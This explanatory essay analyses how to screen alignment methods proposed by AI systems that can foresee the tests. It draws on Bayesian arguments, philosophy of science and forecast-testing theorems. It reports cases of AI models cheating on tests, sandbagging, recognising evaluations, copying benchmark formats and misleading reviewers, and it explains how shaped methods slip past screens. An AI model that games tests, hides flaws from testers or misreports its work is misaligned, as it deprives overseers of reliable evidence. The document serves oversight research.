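# Screening alignment methods proposed by an AI that can foresee the tests

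## The screening problem: who proposes, who tests, and what the proposer may know

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Much of that work is training, in which developers choose data and a training procedure, apply them to a model, and study the result. An alignment method is the procedure together with its data, and the produced model is the model that results from applying it.

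People used to devise all alignment methods. AI systems now devise some of them, and the obvious way to decide which to keep is a screen. An AI system, the proposer, suggests a method, and people train a model with it. A tester, which may be a team of people, other AI systems or both, then runs a set of tests (the test battery) on the produced model. If the tester finds no misbehaviour, the developers accept the method. The screen is meant to keep out bad methods, those whose produced models would misbehave in use however well they score on the tests.

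The screen gets weaker if the proposer can foresee the tests. Suppose the tests check whether a model sticks to correct answers about history and science when a user pushes back. A method that trains the model to hold firm only on those two subjects will pass. The model may still praise a user's hopeless business plan, but its scores will look the same as those of a model that has stopped flattering people altogether.

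### Testing the model instead of reading the proposal

A written recipe is a poor guide to the model it yields, so having experts read the proposal can't reliably replace the training run, even though it would be cheaper. While building A3, an agent that repairs safety failures in language models with little human help, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026, *A3*) got two results that few readers of the recipes would have predicted. They hand-tuned training settings for Qwen 2.5, a small open model. When they applied the same settings to Llama 3.1, a model of similar size, its score on the MMLU-Pro knowledge benchmark fell from 46% to 12%. They also trained Qwen on an existing dataset about sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and the model did worse on an outside sycophancy benchmark.

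The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), points out that people assessing a colleague's research often have good evidence that the colleague is trying to do it well. That evidence may be harder to get for an AI system, in which case reviewers must rely more on checking the work itself. He also thinks people have a fairly strong record of judging research that they can test by experiment, and a weak one where they can only think and argue.

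A tester learns more from a failure than from a pass. If the produced model lies to a user in one test, and the transcript was read correctly, then it lies to users in at least some circumstances, however many honest answers it gives elsewhere. A pass means only that these tests found nothing. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody can safely put an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. The tests are therefore always proxies, such as honesty tests and measurements of a model's internal workings. A bad method that does well on the proxies will also pass.

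### Three kinds of proposer

How much damage foresight does depends on what the proposer is after.

The mildest case is a score optimiser, which varies the data mix or the learning rate, keeps whatever scores best, and optimises for nothing else. A3 works roughly like this. A score optimiser can still propose a shaped method, meaning a bad method chosen or adjusted so that it passes, without any intention to deceive. If it tries enough variants, some will suit the tests by luck, and it will keep those.

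A cheating proposer pursues high scores by any means. It might slip test questions into the training data, tamper with the scoring code, or report an experiment it never ran. Current models do similar things. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures for coding tasks that have no solution. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished the task in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks encourage cheating, so these rates should not be applied to alignment research, but they show that the systems developers would use as proposers can cheat.

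A scheming proposer, meaning one that covertly pursues a goal the developers did not intend while appearing cooperative, also cares what the produced model will do after acceptance. (Some writers reserve "scheming" for an AI that behaves well in training in order to gain power later, but the broader sense is more useful to a tester.) The schemer might want a successor that shares its goals, or a monitor with a blind spot, and a passing score is only a means to that end. It may even sandbag, turning in mediocre work and withholding good research it could have done. Carlsmith lists this among the complications that scheming brings, since being able to tell good research from bad doesn't help testers if the good research never arrives.

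These differences matter when the tester decides what to hide. If a score optimiser never sees a test or gets a score from it, nothing pushes its method towards passing that test in particular. A cheating proposer may go looking for the test. A scheming proposer may not need to find it, since it can work out what a careful tester would check and put the flaw elsewhere. All three can submit a plausible method with good results, and the tester will often not know which kind of proposer sent it.

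### What the proposer may know about the battery

A3 is a convenient example because it describes the whole loop, which starts from one instance of bad behaviour. The agent hypothesises which kinds of query trigger that behaviour, writes harmful queries and harmless counterparts for each hypothesis, and trains the model on a mixture that it adjusts each round.

Some of what a proposer knows is public. Zhang and colleagues checked their repaired models on established benchmarks for sycophancy and political neutrality, and on two general tests of ability. A proposer trained on internet text may have seen the questions in such benchmarks, or at least the papers describing the benchmarks.

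Developers also have to tell the proposer what to aim for. A3's target was a safety failure rate below 5% and a loss of no more than 1% on the capability benchmarks, with as few refusals of harmless requests as possible. Targets like these reveal which properties count, though not the test questions. A proposer can also infer from the omissions which properties probably don't count.

The proposer can also learn something about the tests from each score it gets back, even if it never sees the questions. A3 chose settings over 30 rounds, each time with access to the results of all earlier rounds.

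Finally, the proposer can guess what the tests will be. Carlsmith notes that frontier models will by default have been trained on the alignment literature. A model that has learned from that literature can roughly predict what alignment researchers worry about and how they test for it, even if the testers keep a particular battery of tests secret.

In A3 the proposer goes further and writes part of its own test. The system generates the queries and sets aside about a tenth of its hypotheses, chosen to differ from the training ones, for a final evaluation. On this self-made set, the repaired Qwen model failed 5.3% of the time on sycophancy, and a tester who saw only that number would have thought the problem nearly solved. On the outside benchmark, its sycophancy score fell from 68% to 42%, which is a real improvement but still leaves a lot of sycophancy. The two tests differ in content and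 scoring, so the gap between 5.3% and 42% doesn't cleanly measure how far the method had fitted its own test.

### How far AI systems already do this work

A3 chooses data and settings within a recipe that people designed. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers (AARs), the subject of an August 2026 study, are agents that propose, run and revise alignment experiments. Neither is left to run an alignment programme by itself.

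In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI* (2026), the company rated its research tasks on an automation scale from the research group Epoch AI and found that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, doing large pieces under close direction. It doesn't run any measured area fully on its own. The figures are self-reported and cover AI research in general. They don't measure how many alignment methods Claude proposed or how many of those the company adopted.

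An 11-week outside investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, supports this. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic had made as much progress in one year as it would have made in about two at the earlier pace. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, which people used mainly as a research assistant, and saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Other researchers will struggle to check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

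Today the proposer mostly works under human direction, and people can still choose its tests. That could change quickly, but it is a better starting position than having the AI also run the screening.

### Looking for a proposer that schemes

The most direct evidence on scheming comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI research assistants would sabotage safety research. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

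Each model played an assistant inside an AI company whose job was to change, improve or monitor a model's behaviour. A second AI wrote the user's messages and invented the tools' output, and it could rewind a conversation to try a different approach. The researchers varied the purpose of the work, such as making a model less inclined to protect itself or better at maths, and the activity, such as writing training data, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor. They also varied whether the assistant was working on itself or on another model, and whether it worked alone or with a user. Every scenario gave the assistant chances to do the job badly on purpose.

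Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An AI grader flagged a small share of the conversations, but people read a sample of those and found only false alarms. The researchers did often see refusals. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 objected to the aim of the research, to training themselves, or to making sweeping changes without human approval. Refusals are awkward for a tester but much less dangerous than sabotage, because the tester can see them.

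The weak point is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. With reasoning switched on, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. When the researchers asked models directly to tell test transcripts from real ones, the models did little better than chance on ordinary coding tasks but could pick out the sabotage scenarios, often citing the high stakes. Souly and colleagues concede that a model that sabotages only when it is confident of escaping notice might have behaved well throughout. They also could not read GPT-5's reasoning.

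On this evidence, nobody has observed a scheming proposer, but the evidence is one study of four models from 2025, and Anthropic has trained newer ones since. The study also examined a somewhat different problem, because its models carried out research tasks that people had set and none had to get its own method past a battery of tests. It is some evidence that those four models were not saboteurs, but very little evidence about what a capable saboteur would do if it knew the tests in advance.

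### Whether the arrangement can work

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is the most hopeful of the writers on this problem. In *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that AI systems can take over alignment research wherever people have made progress measurable. His main example is automated auditing, in which one AI tries to provoke misbehaviour from a model and another judges the transcript. He calls it very imperfect but still the best measure available. Where no measure exists, he suggests writing a scoring guide, letting the automated researchers optimise against it, and refining it until it is hard to game. That may well produce useful methods, but it also gives the automated researchers many rounds of feedback on what the tester rewards, so the final score is weaker evidence than it looks. Leike warns that once people can no longer understand what models do, the work will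 feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, under three conditions. People must be able to evaluate the research well enough. They must prevent scheming, or else get safe, expert-level work out of schemers. And they must put in the time, computing power and staff. In 2025, he thought the models of the day were quite unlikely to be scheming. He writes that using possible schemers should scare people, and he would accept it only as a temporary measure, for work whose quality people can check robustly. Screening by experiment is close to the kind of checking he trusts most. His optimism gives less reason to believe that a system that passed the tests will behave in use, because that is harder to test.

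Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan can go badly wrong even if no AI schemes. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they are least likely to catch. Several of these mistakes may also share a cause, which would make many favourable results weaker evidence than they seem. In most sciences later work eventually exposes an error, but here the developers might deploy a misaligned model before that happens. A tester who accepts this argument still has reason to worry when the proposer is honest, because an honest proposer under enough pressure to score well can still deliver a method that works on the tests but hardly anywhere else.

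## Working out what a passed test is worth

What a pass is worth depends on how often good methods pass the battery and how often bad ones do.

### From a pass to a probability

The likelihood ratio of a pass compares those two rates:

likelihood ratio = P(pass if good) / P(pass if bad)

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the odds that the method is good after a pass. They equal the odds before the pass multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

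Suppose half of a proposer's methods are good, so the odds that any one of them is good start at 1 to 1. If 90% of good methods pass and 10% of bad ones do, the ratio of the pass rates is 9. A pass multiplies the odds by that ratio, to 9 to 1, so a method that passes has a 90% chance of being good. Now suppose the proposer knows the tests well enough that 85% of its bad methods pass. The ratio drops to 0.9/0.85, or about 1.06, and passing the same tests raises the chance only from 50% to 51%.

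The starting odds matter too. If only one method in ten is good, a ratio of 9 brings a passing method's chance of being good to only 50%. Philosophers have raised a similar problem for the argument that successful scientific theories must be true. *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation* (Barnes, 2022) records the objection that nobody knows what fraction of all proposed theories are true.

Testers seldom know any of these numbers precisely. The formula is still useful, because it leads to a limit that extra testing can't remove.

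### Why more foreseen tests stop helping

Let s be the share of bad methods that are shaped, and let q be the chance that a shaped method passes the whole battery. The other bad methods have ordinary faults that nobody fitted to the tests. Let r be their chance of passing. Then:

P(pass if bad) = s × q + (1 − s) × r

More tests can push r towards zero, but P(pass if bad) can't fall below s × q. Since P(pass if good) can't exceed 1, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/(s × q).

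Suppose there are 100 methods, 50 good and 50 bad, and 10 of the bad ones are shaped, so s is 0.2. If the proposer foresees every test, q is 1 and the ceiling is 5. Even if the battery rejects all 40 ordinary bad methods and passes every good one, 10 of the 60 accepted methods will be bad. The chance that an accepted method is good is then 50 in 60, or 83%, and adding more tests that the proposer foresees will not raise it.

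The table below gives the chance that a method is good after it has passed every test, if that chance was 50% before testing. Each test independently catches half of the ordinary bad methods and none of the shaped ones.

| Number of foreseen tests | No bad methods are shaped | One bad method in five is shaped | One in five is shaped, and good methods fail each test 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
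| 1 | 67% | 63% | 61% |
| 5 | 97% | 82% | 77% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 83% | 75% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 83% | 64% |

The last column is the most realistic, since good methods sometimes fail by accident. In that column, the value of a pass peaks at about six tests and then falls. Beyond that peak, each extra test rejects a few more good methods and no shaped ones, so shaped methods make up a growing share of the methods that pass.

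The ceiling rises as q falls. If the proposer did not foresee a test, and the test catches half of the shaped methods, q falls to 0.5 and the ceiling rises to 10, which would take a 50% prior to at most 91%. If the test catches nine in ten, the ceiling is 50 and the limit is 98%. Held-out tests, random selection and separate testers all lower q by making a shaped method less likely to fit the tests it is given.

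Testers have less control over s, which depends mostly on the proposer. A score optimiser that keeps the best of 30 variants chooses almost every method it submits by score, so s may be close to 1. A cautious tester can assume that s is 1, which leaves a ceiling of 1/q, and estimate q by planting flawed methods.

### When a failure keeps its force

For a failed test, the useful ratio is P(fail if bad) / P(fail if good). In the example where 90% of good methods and 85% of bad ones pass, 10% of good methods and 15% of bad ones fail, so the ratio is 1.5. A failure is also weak evidence, since it lowers the chance that the method is good only from 50% to 40%.

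If good methods instead fail only once in a thousand, and bad methods still pass 85% of the time, a pass is still weak evidence. It raises the chance that a method is good to only 54%. But a failure lowers that chance to below 1%, because bad methods are now 150 times as likely to fail as good ones.

Refuting a method is easier than confirming it when its proposer can foresee the tests. Foresight makes failures rarer by helping bad methods pass, but it doesn't make good methods fail. So if good methods never fail in a certain way, one such failure proves a method bad, however well its proposer knew the tests. A pass could prove a method good only if no bad method could pass, and a proposer who foresees the tests can design a bad method that does.

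Some failures are much stronger evidence against a method than others. In the A3 experiments, the target was a failure rate below 5%, and a good method could slightly exceed such a threshold through sampling noise. But a good method should almost never produce a model that tells a user it ran a safety check when it didn't. A tester who sees this failure still has to rule out a fault in the test.

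In 1919, astronomers had to decide whether a failed test counted against a theory. They had photographed stars during an eclipse to check Einstein's prediction that the sun bends starlight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts that two results agreed with him and a third seemed to refute him. The astronomers discarded the third because they believed the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. A true theory can easily fail a test done with a damaged mirror, so they had good reason to discount the failure, although one later critic doubts that the mirror was to blame. Broken scoring code or a botched training run can likewise make a good alignment method fail. But testers may find such an excuse for every failure, particularly if the AI that proposed the method supplies the excuses.

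### Severe tests

The philosopher Karl Popper thought a confirmation should count only if it came from a risky prediction, one we would have expected to fail without the theory. He called a theory that survives such tests corroborated and said scientists may accept it tentatively, but he denied that corroboration makes it even probable. *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006) describes corroboration, in his view, as at most a report of how the theory has done so far, which gives no licence to rely on it. Anyone deciding whether to use a model needs more than that, because accepting an alignment method means relying on what the model will do next.

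Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, keeps Popper's demand for hard tests but thinks that passing them can justify relying on a claim. Her minimal requirement in *Severe Testing* (2019) is that a conjecture has not passed a severe test if people have done little or nothing that would have refuted it. Mayo and Spanos require both that the result agree with the claim and that the test would very likely have given a worse result if the claim were false. Their example is a student who gets a very high mark in a hard exam. The mark is good evidence that she knows the material if someone who didn't know it would be extremely unlikely to do as well. It would be much weaker evidence if students could have seen the questions beforehand.

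The second condition amounts to requiring that P(pass if bad) be very low. Mayo and Spanos use severity to describe how well a test has probed a claim. They don't combine this probability with a prior, as Bayes' rule does, to calculate how likely the claim is to be true.

Their approach also shows which faults the tests have checked for, which the ceiling hides. They ask how often a claim would pass under each specific way of being false, whereas P(pass if bad) averages over all of them. An ordinary bad method passes the table's battery of ten foreseen tests about once in a thousand tries, so the battery has severely tested the claim that the method has no ordinary fault, but a shaped method passes every time, so the battery has not tested for shaping at all. A tester who reports only that the method is 83% likely to be good leaves out this difference, which indicates what test to add.

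### Does it matter that someone built the method to fit?

Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether a theory gains more support from prediction than from accommodation, in which its author already knew the facts and built the theory to fit them. The debate matters for screening because a proposer who knows the tests can build a method to fit them.

Patrick Maher uses a thought experiment to argue that predicting results is stronger evidence of a reliable method than fitting known ones. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and adds that the hundredth will be heads. Another person writes down all 100 results before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust only the second person about the hundredth. Likelihood ratios explain why. A blind guesser would get 99 tosses right with a probability of one in 2 to the power of 99,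 so the second person almost certainly has a reliable method. The first person had already seen the 99 results and could recite them with or without one. In a screen, the tests correspond to the 99 tosses and the model's behaviour in use to the hundredth.

The economist John Maynard Keynes thought that prediction had no special virtue. People who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some independent reason for it, and he held that this reason, rather than the timing, supplies the extra support. The philosopher Colin Howson added that facts can support a hypothesis perfectly well even when someone built the hypothesis to fit them. If someone draws a large sample of tickets from an urn, counts the black ones, and concludes that about the same share of all the tickets is black, the conclusion is sound even though it came from the data.

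Mayo gives an even simpler example, in which someone averages the exam scores of a whole class and announces the result. The announcement was bound to fit the scores, but it couldn't have fitted them if it were false. Building a claim to fit the data does harm only if the claim could fit and still be wrong. Similarly, if the tests covered everything the model would ever have to do, no bad training method could pass, so q would be zero and the tester could publish every question. Alignment tests are hardly ever that complete, since they sample a few situations from an enormous number.

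Several philosophers defend a weaker form of the preference for prediction. Peter Lipton pointed to fudging, in which a theorist who must account for an awkward fact bends the theory to fit it and may not notice the damage. For example, when defenders of phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to give off, found that some things gain weight as they burn, they proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. Hitchcock and Sober argue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that the problem is overfitting, which means matching the accidents of a particular set of data. On their account, whether a theory predicted the data matters only when an evaluator can't inspect the competing theories and measure the overfitting directly.

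Roger White compares the theorist to an archer. An arrow in the target is evidence of good aim, but a theory designed to match a fact would match it whether or not the theorist was any good at finding the truth. White thinks this matters even to people who know all the evidence, because they still can't tell exactly how reliable their own ways of forming theories are.

These arguments favour prediction most strongly where evaluators can't tell by inspection whether a theory is sound or has been bent to fit the results. People who test training methods are in that position, because they can't tell from a method's description how the resulting model will behave. They should therefore treat the method's history as evidence, including which tests the proposer knew about and how many scores it received while developing the method.

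Testers should also take seriously an argument on the other side. Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out that there is less reason to suspect someone manipulated or invented the data when a theorist built the theory to fit them. A theorist who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to make it appear. A proposer that predicts a high score may have the same motive, and if it can edit the scoring code, it also has the opportunity. A successful prediction is therefore worth much less if the proposer could have altered the result.

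### An expert who knows nothing and passes

Philosophers in this debate usually assume that the theorist is at worst mistaken. Economists have studied a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject and only wants to pass the test.

Their work began with calibration, a common test of weather forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other figure. Foster and Hart (2023) show how little this can require with an example in which it rains every second day. One forecaster says 100% and 0% on alternate days and is always right. Another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, though the second can't tell a wet day from a dry one.

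That forecaster had to know how often it rains. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that even this is unnecessary. It treated forecasting as a game against Nature and showed that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can be almost sure of good calibration whatever the weather does.

*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) works through a test that looks better but that the impostor is still likely to pass. The tester picks a benchmark forecast, and the expert passes if the weather that occurs was more likely under the expert's forecast than under the benchmark. Suppose the test lasts three days, each wet or dry, and the benchmark gives each of the eight possible sequences a probability of one in eight. The impostor picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible, and gives each of the other seven a probability of one in seven. Since one in seven is higher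 than one in eight, the impostor fails only if the excluded sequence occurs. The chance of that is one in eight whatever the weather, and in a ten-day test it is one in 1,024.

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that the problem is general. Suppose a test gives its verdict after a fixed number of days, and anyone who reports the true probabilities passes with a probability of at least 95%, whatever those probabilities are. Then someone who knows nothing about the weather can use a suitable, partly random method of forecasting to pass with a probability of at least 95% on every possible sequence of days. The same holds for any other figure in place of 95%. With 95%, the likelihood ratio of a pass can't exceed 1/0.95, or about 1.05.

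The proof uses the minimax theorem, which applies to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In this game, Nature chooses the weather and the forecaster tries to pass the test. If Nature had to reveal its probabilities first, the forecaster could repeat them and, by assumption, would pass at least 95% of the time. The theorem shows that moving first is no disadvantage to a player who may randomise. So the forecaster must have a random strategy that does just as well without any knowledge of the weather, though working it out requires full knowledge of the test.

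Popper's requirement that a theory be falsifiable doesn't screen out ignorant experts either. In *Falsifiability*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2011) describe a tester, Alice, who wants to hire an expert, Bob. She demands a theory that rules something out, pays him a little for it, and fines him heavily if the thing he ruled out happens. Their 2008 working paper starts with an urn of coloured balls. If there are ten possible colours, an ignorant Bob can name one at random as impossible and be wrong at most one time in ten, whatever the urn contains.

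With a longer series of observations he can do much better. He divides the future into longer and longer blocks, picks one random sequence of outcomes for each block, and predicts that it won't occur there. Any of the endless blocks could refute his theory, but with two possible outcomes a day and blocks of 10, 11, 12 days and so on, the chance that any prediction ever fails is below one in 500. Olszewski and Sandroni show that he can make this risk as small as he likes, so no fine is large enough to deter him.

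They also found a difference between rewarding success and punishing failure. If Alice pays only when later data agree with the theory, any contract that attracts a real expert also attracts an impostor, under technical conditions that include keeping payments in the remote future small. But a contract based on penalties can attract only the real expert. Alice pays Bob a small sum at the start. For each theory, she finds an event that the theory makes very unlikely, such as a run of at least a thousand white swans followed by a black one, and Bob pays her a larger sum if it ever happens. A real expert knows that the risk is small. An ignorant Bob who judges every choice by its worst outcome will refuse, because for any random mixture of theories, some very long run of white swans followed by a black one would refute most of them.

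This gives some formal support to the idea that refutation is a better guide than confirmation, but the contract wouldn't be much use in practice. Olszewski and Sandroni acknowledge that the impostor fails only on those peculiar sequences. The contract also has no end date, so Bob remains liable however long Alice waits, whereas a screen has to accept or reject a method by some date.

### What carries over to training methods

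Sandroni's theorem depends on several assumptions. The tester must pass everyone who reports the truth, whatever the truth is, and must decide by a deadline. The impostor knows the test, can announce any theory, can randomise, and has unlimited computing power. The forecast does not affect the weather.

The biggest difference is that an impostor can announce any probabilities, whereas a proposer must supply a method that makes a real model pass when people run it. The proof relies on the impostor's free choice of forecast, because it means the forecaster can always respond to Nature with the right answer. A bad method that passes may not exist, or the proposer may be unable to find it, so q may be well below 1 even if the proposer knows every test.

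A tester of alignment methods also has more freedom than someone judging forecasts under the theorem's conditions, who must accept any true theory, however strange. The tester can reject a good method because it is too opaque to examine, and lose only that method. The tester can also put the model that a method produces in thousands of situations and rerun any of them, whereas a weather forecast can be checked only against the one course the weather takes.

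In other ways, someone testing an alignment method is worse off than someone testing a weather forecaster. Unlike the ignorant impostor in the theorem, a proposer may know exactly what is wrong with its method and which situations the tests leave out. It may not need to randomise either, since it can propose a method that reliably passes a known test. And forecasts can eventually be checked against the weather, whereas a tester who must decide before the model is in use sees only proxies for how it will behave.

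So the theorem shows how weak a test can be if it is public and accepts every good submission, whatever its form, even when each fixed wrong answer would risk failing, but it doesn't prove that screening must fail.

### Restricted theories and hard tests

The same economists found ways to catch the impostor by dropping one of the assumptions. The most practical is to limit what the expert may claim.

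Suppose everyone agrees that the data come from tosses of a single coin with a fixed but unknown bias, and an expert must name that bias. The benchmark is an average over all possible biases, weighted equally, and the expert passes if the actual tosses were likelier under the named bias than under that average. If 100 tosses give 50 heads, only a bias between about 0.40 and 0.60 passes, so someone picking a number at random has about a 20% chance of passing. If 10,000 tosses give 5,000 heads, the range shrinks to between about 0.485 and 0.515, and the chance falls to 3%. The impostor cannot hedge by announcing something close to the average, because the rules allow only a single bias.

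Pomatto proves more generally that a class of theories is testable if and only if there is a way to spread belief over the class so that the averaged forecast is very far from every theory in it. The class of theories in which tomorrow's weather depends only on today's meets this condition, but a class of small variations on one baseline theory does not, because the averaged forecast stays too close to the theories in the class.

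Other restrictions require the expert to commit. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) presents a test in which the expert names a date by which they will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. Someone who knows the process passes, and an uninformed expert can't manipulate the test. *Claim Validation* (2014) finds that if the rules require experts to accept well-supported claims as probably true, testers can catch impostors who would otherwise escape through endless scepticism.

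A tester of alignment methods could borrow the idea by asking the proposer to predict, before training, what the trained model will do on particular kinds of input and how often. The tester would then reject proposals too vague to be proved wrong. The theorems don't cover this case, and a proposer that knows its method is shaped to pass the foreseen tests could still predict the results of those tests accurately. The predictions are worth more if the tester chooses the inputs afterwards.

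The remaining option is to make cheating too hard to compute. The theorem shows that the impostor's random strategy exists, but it puts no limit on the computation needed to find it. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) presents a test that runs quickly but that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by solving computational problems widely believed to be intractable.

An earlier report by Fortnow and Vohra (2006) includes a simpler version based on factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a larger number. The tester reads the sequence of outcomes as a large number followed by a possible list of its factors. To check the list, the tester only has to multiply the factors and confirm that they are prime. If the list is correct, the forecaster fails unless they had given it a reasonable probability once the number was known. A forecaster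 who knows the true process will rarely fail, but one who can pass whatever the process is must be able to factor any number, which would break many of the codes in commercial use.

Fortnow and Vohra conclude that Sandroni's result has "little relevance to the testing of practical forecasting algorithms". That is reasonable for forecasting, although their tests assume that Nature can produce complicated patterns of this sort. They also prove that no forecaster can ignorantly pass every test that is allowed somewhat more computing time than the forecaster uses. An alignment tester can't count on that advantage if the proposer is the more powerful system. The tester would need the equivalent of factoring, a test that takes little computation to score but is harder to fake than to pass honestly. The mathematics shows that such tests exist for forecasts, but not how to build one that detects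 a misaligned model.

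## How a bad method can come to pass the tests

The most evidence a pass can provide depends on q, the chance that a shaped method passes the battery. Four things can raise q. The proposer may try many methods and keep the best scorer. Its training data may resemble the tests. It may choose among methods that score alike but behave differently elsewhere. Or the model that the method produces may behave well only when it recognises a test. None of these requires an intention to deceive, although a proposer with that intention can exploit some of them more effectively.

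The August 2026 study of Anthropic's AARs is the most complete record of AI proposers working against a known set of tests, and it is relevant to all four.

### The automated researchers and their score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to repair ten alignment failures in open models of two to seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. (An April study, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), had given Claude agents a different problem, using weak models to supervise the training of stronger ones.) The ten failures were:

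- sycophancy
- jailbreaks, meaning compliance with a harmful request in disguise
- prompt injection, meaning obedience to instructions hidden in the data a model is processing
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violation
- reward hacking, meaning exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty

Four agents first surveyed the literature, then five others worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the leaderboard, ranked a few candidate methods, wrote up its top choice and used it to train the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the result. The agents could read one another's findings and code, so each could build on what had worked for the others.

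The agents' briefing named the three to five benchmarks that counted towards the score. It explained what each benchmark measured and how it was scored, gave the model's current score, and included a hint about what would raise that score. The briefing contained no test questions, and a monitor checked the agents' code for benchmark data before any training began.

For each benchmark, the scoring program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

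share closed = (new score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

It then took the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gaps therefore scores 43%, and a method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method whose model did clearly worse on three tests of general ability.

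The agents proposed 1,601 methods. According to Anthropic's summary, the best ones closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. Chen and colleagues then audited selected methods with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI invents scenarios to draw out misbehaviour and a judge rates the model's worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

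The audits are the study's best evidence that the methods changed behaviour and not just benchmark scores, because nobody used the audit results to choose the methods. But the audits compare each method only with no training, so a method can do better than that baseline and still produce a model that nobody should deploy.

Another experiment was closer to what a developer might do in practice. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training, and asked for training data that would repair all ten failures together. The agent tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. In this experiment, though, the agent was optimising the Petri score itself, so the 65% was measured on a test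 that the agent knew and had already used dozens of times.

The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures, which fits the evidence better.

### How often the agents cheated

After the runs, an AI monitor read the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. Some fell into more than one category:

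| What the agent did | Methods | Share of the 39 |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted an unchanged model again, hoping that noise would raise its score | 26 | 67% |
| Built training data that copied a benchmark's format | 10 | 26% |
| Tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules | 8 | 21% |

Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and that was a lucky second run of a method that already worked. None became a method that the study reports.

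The 2.4% rate isn't a reliable estimate for other proposers. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were "not strongly trying to evade detection", and that a more reward-seeking researcher could manipulate evaluations, cherry-pick runs or tamper with scoring. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. It warns that this may not hold for future models. A proposer that kept its plans out of its reasoning could cheat more often yet have a lower recorded rate.

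### What one benchmark teaches

A method can come to fit its tests without any cheating. Chen and colleagues showed this by rerunning the search with only one benchmark in the score.

In the first case, prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark the agents were optimising. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, which they were not optimising, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%. The negative figure means that the model was easier to hijack on that benchmark than before training. A tester with only the first benchmark would have seen a large improvement.

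That experiment covered one team and one failure, so Chen and colleagues repeated it on jailbreaks at a larger scale. Three teams of eight agents worked on the same model, and each team's score came from a different benchmark. Together they proposed 1,188 methods and trained and scored 453 of them. The typical agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% or 79.2% of the gap on its team's benchmark, depending on the team. The researchers then tested each team's winning method on three refusal benchmarks that the team hadn't used. The average change was within 0.03 of zero for all three teams, with scores rising on one of the unseen benchmarks and falling on the other two.

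The agents had no access to the test questions, so leaked questions are an unlikely explanation, and a gain of 70.9% is far too large to be luck. The agents found changes that worked for one style of attack and one way of scoring it, so the model really had become better at that test.

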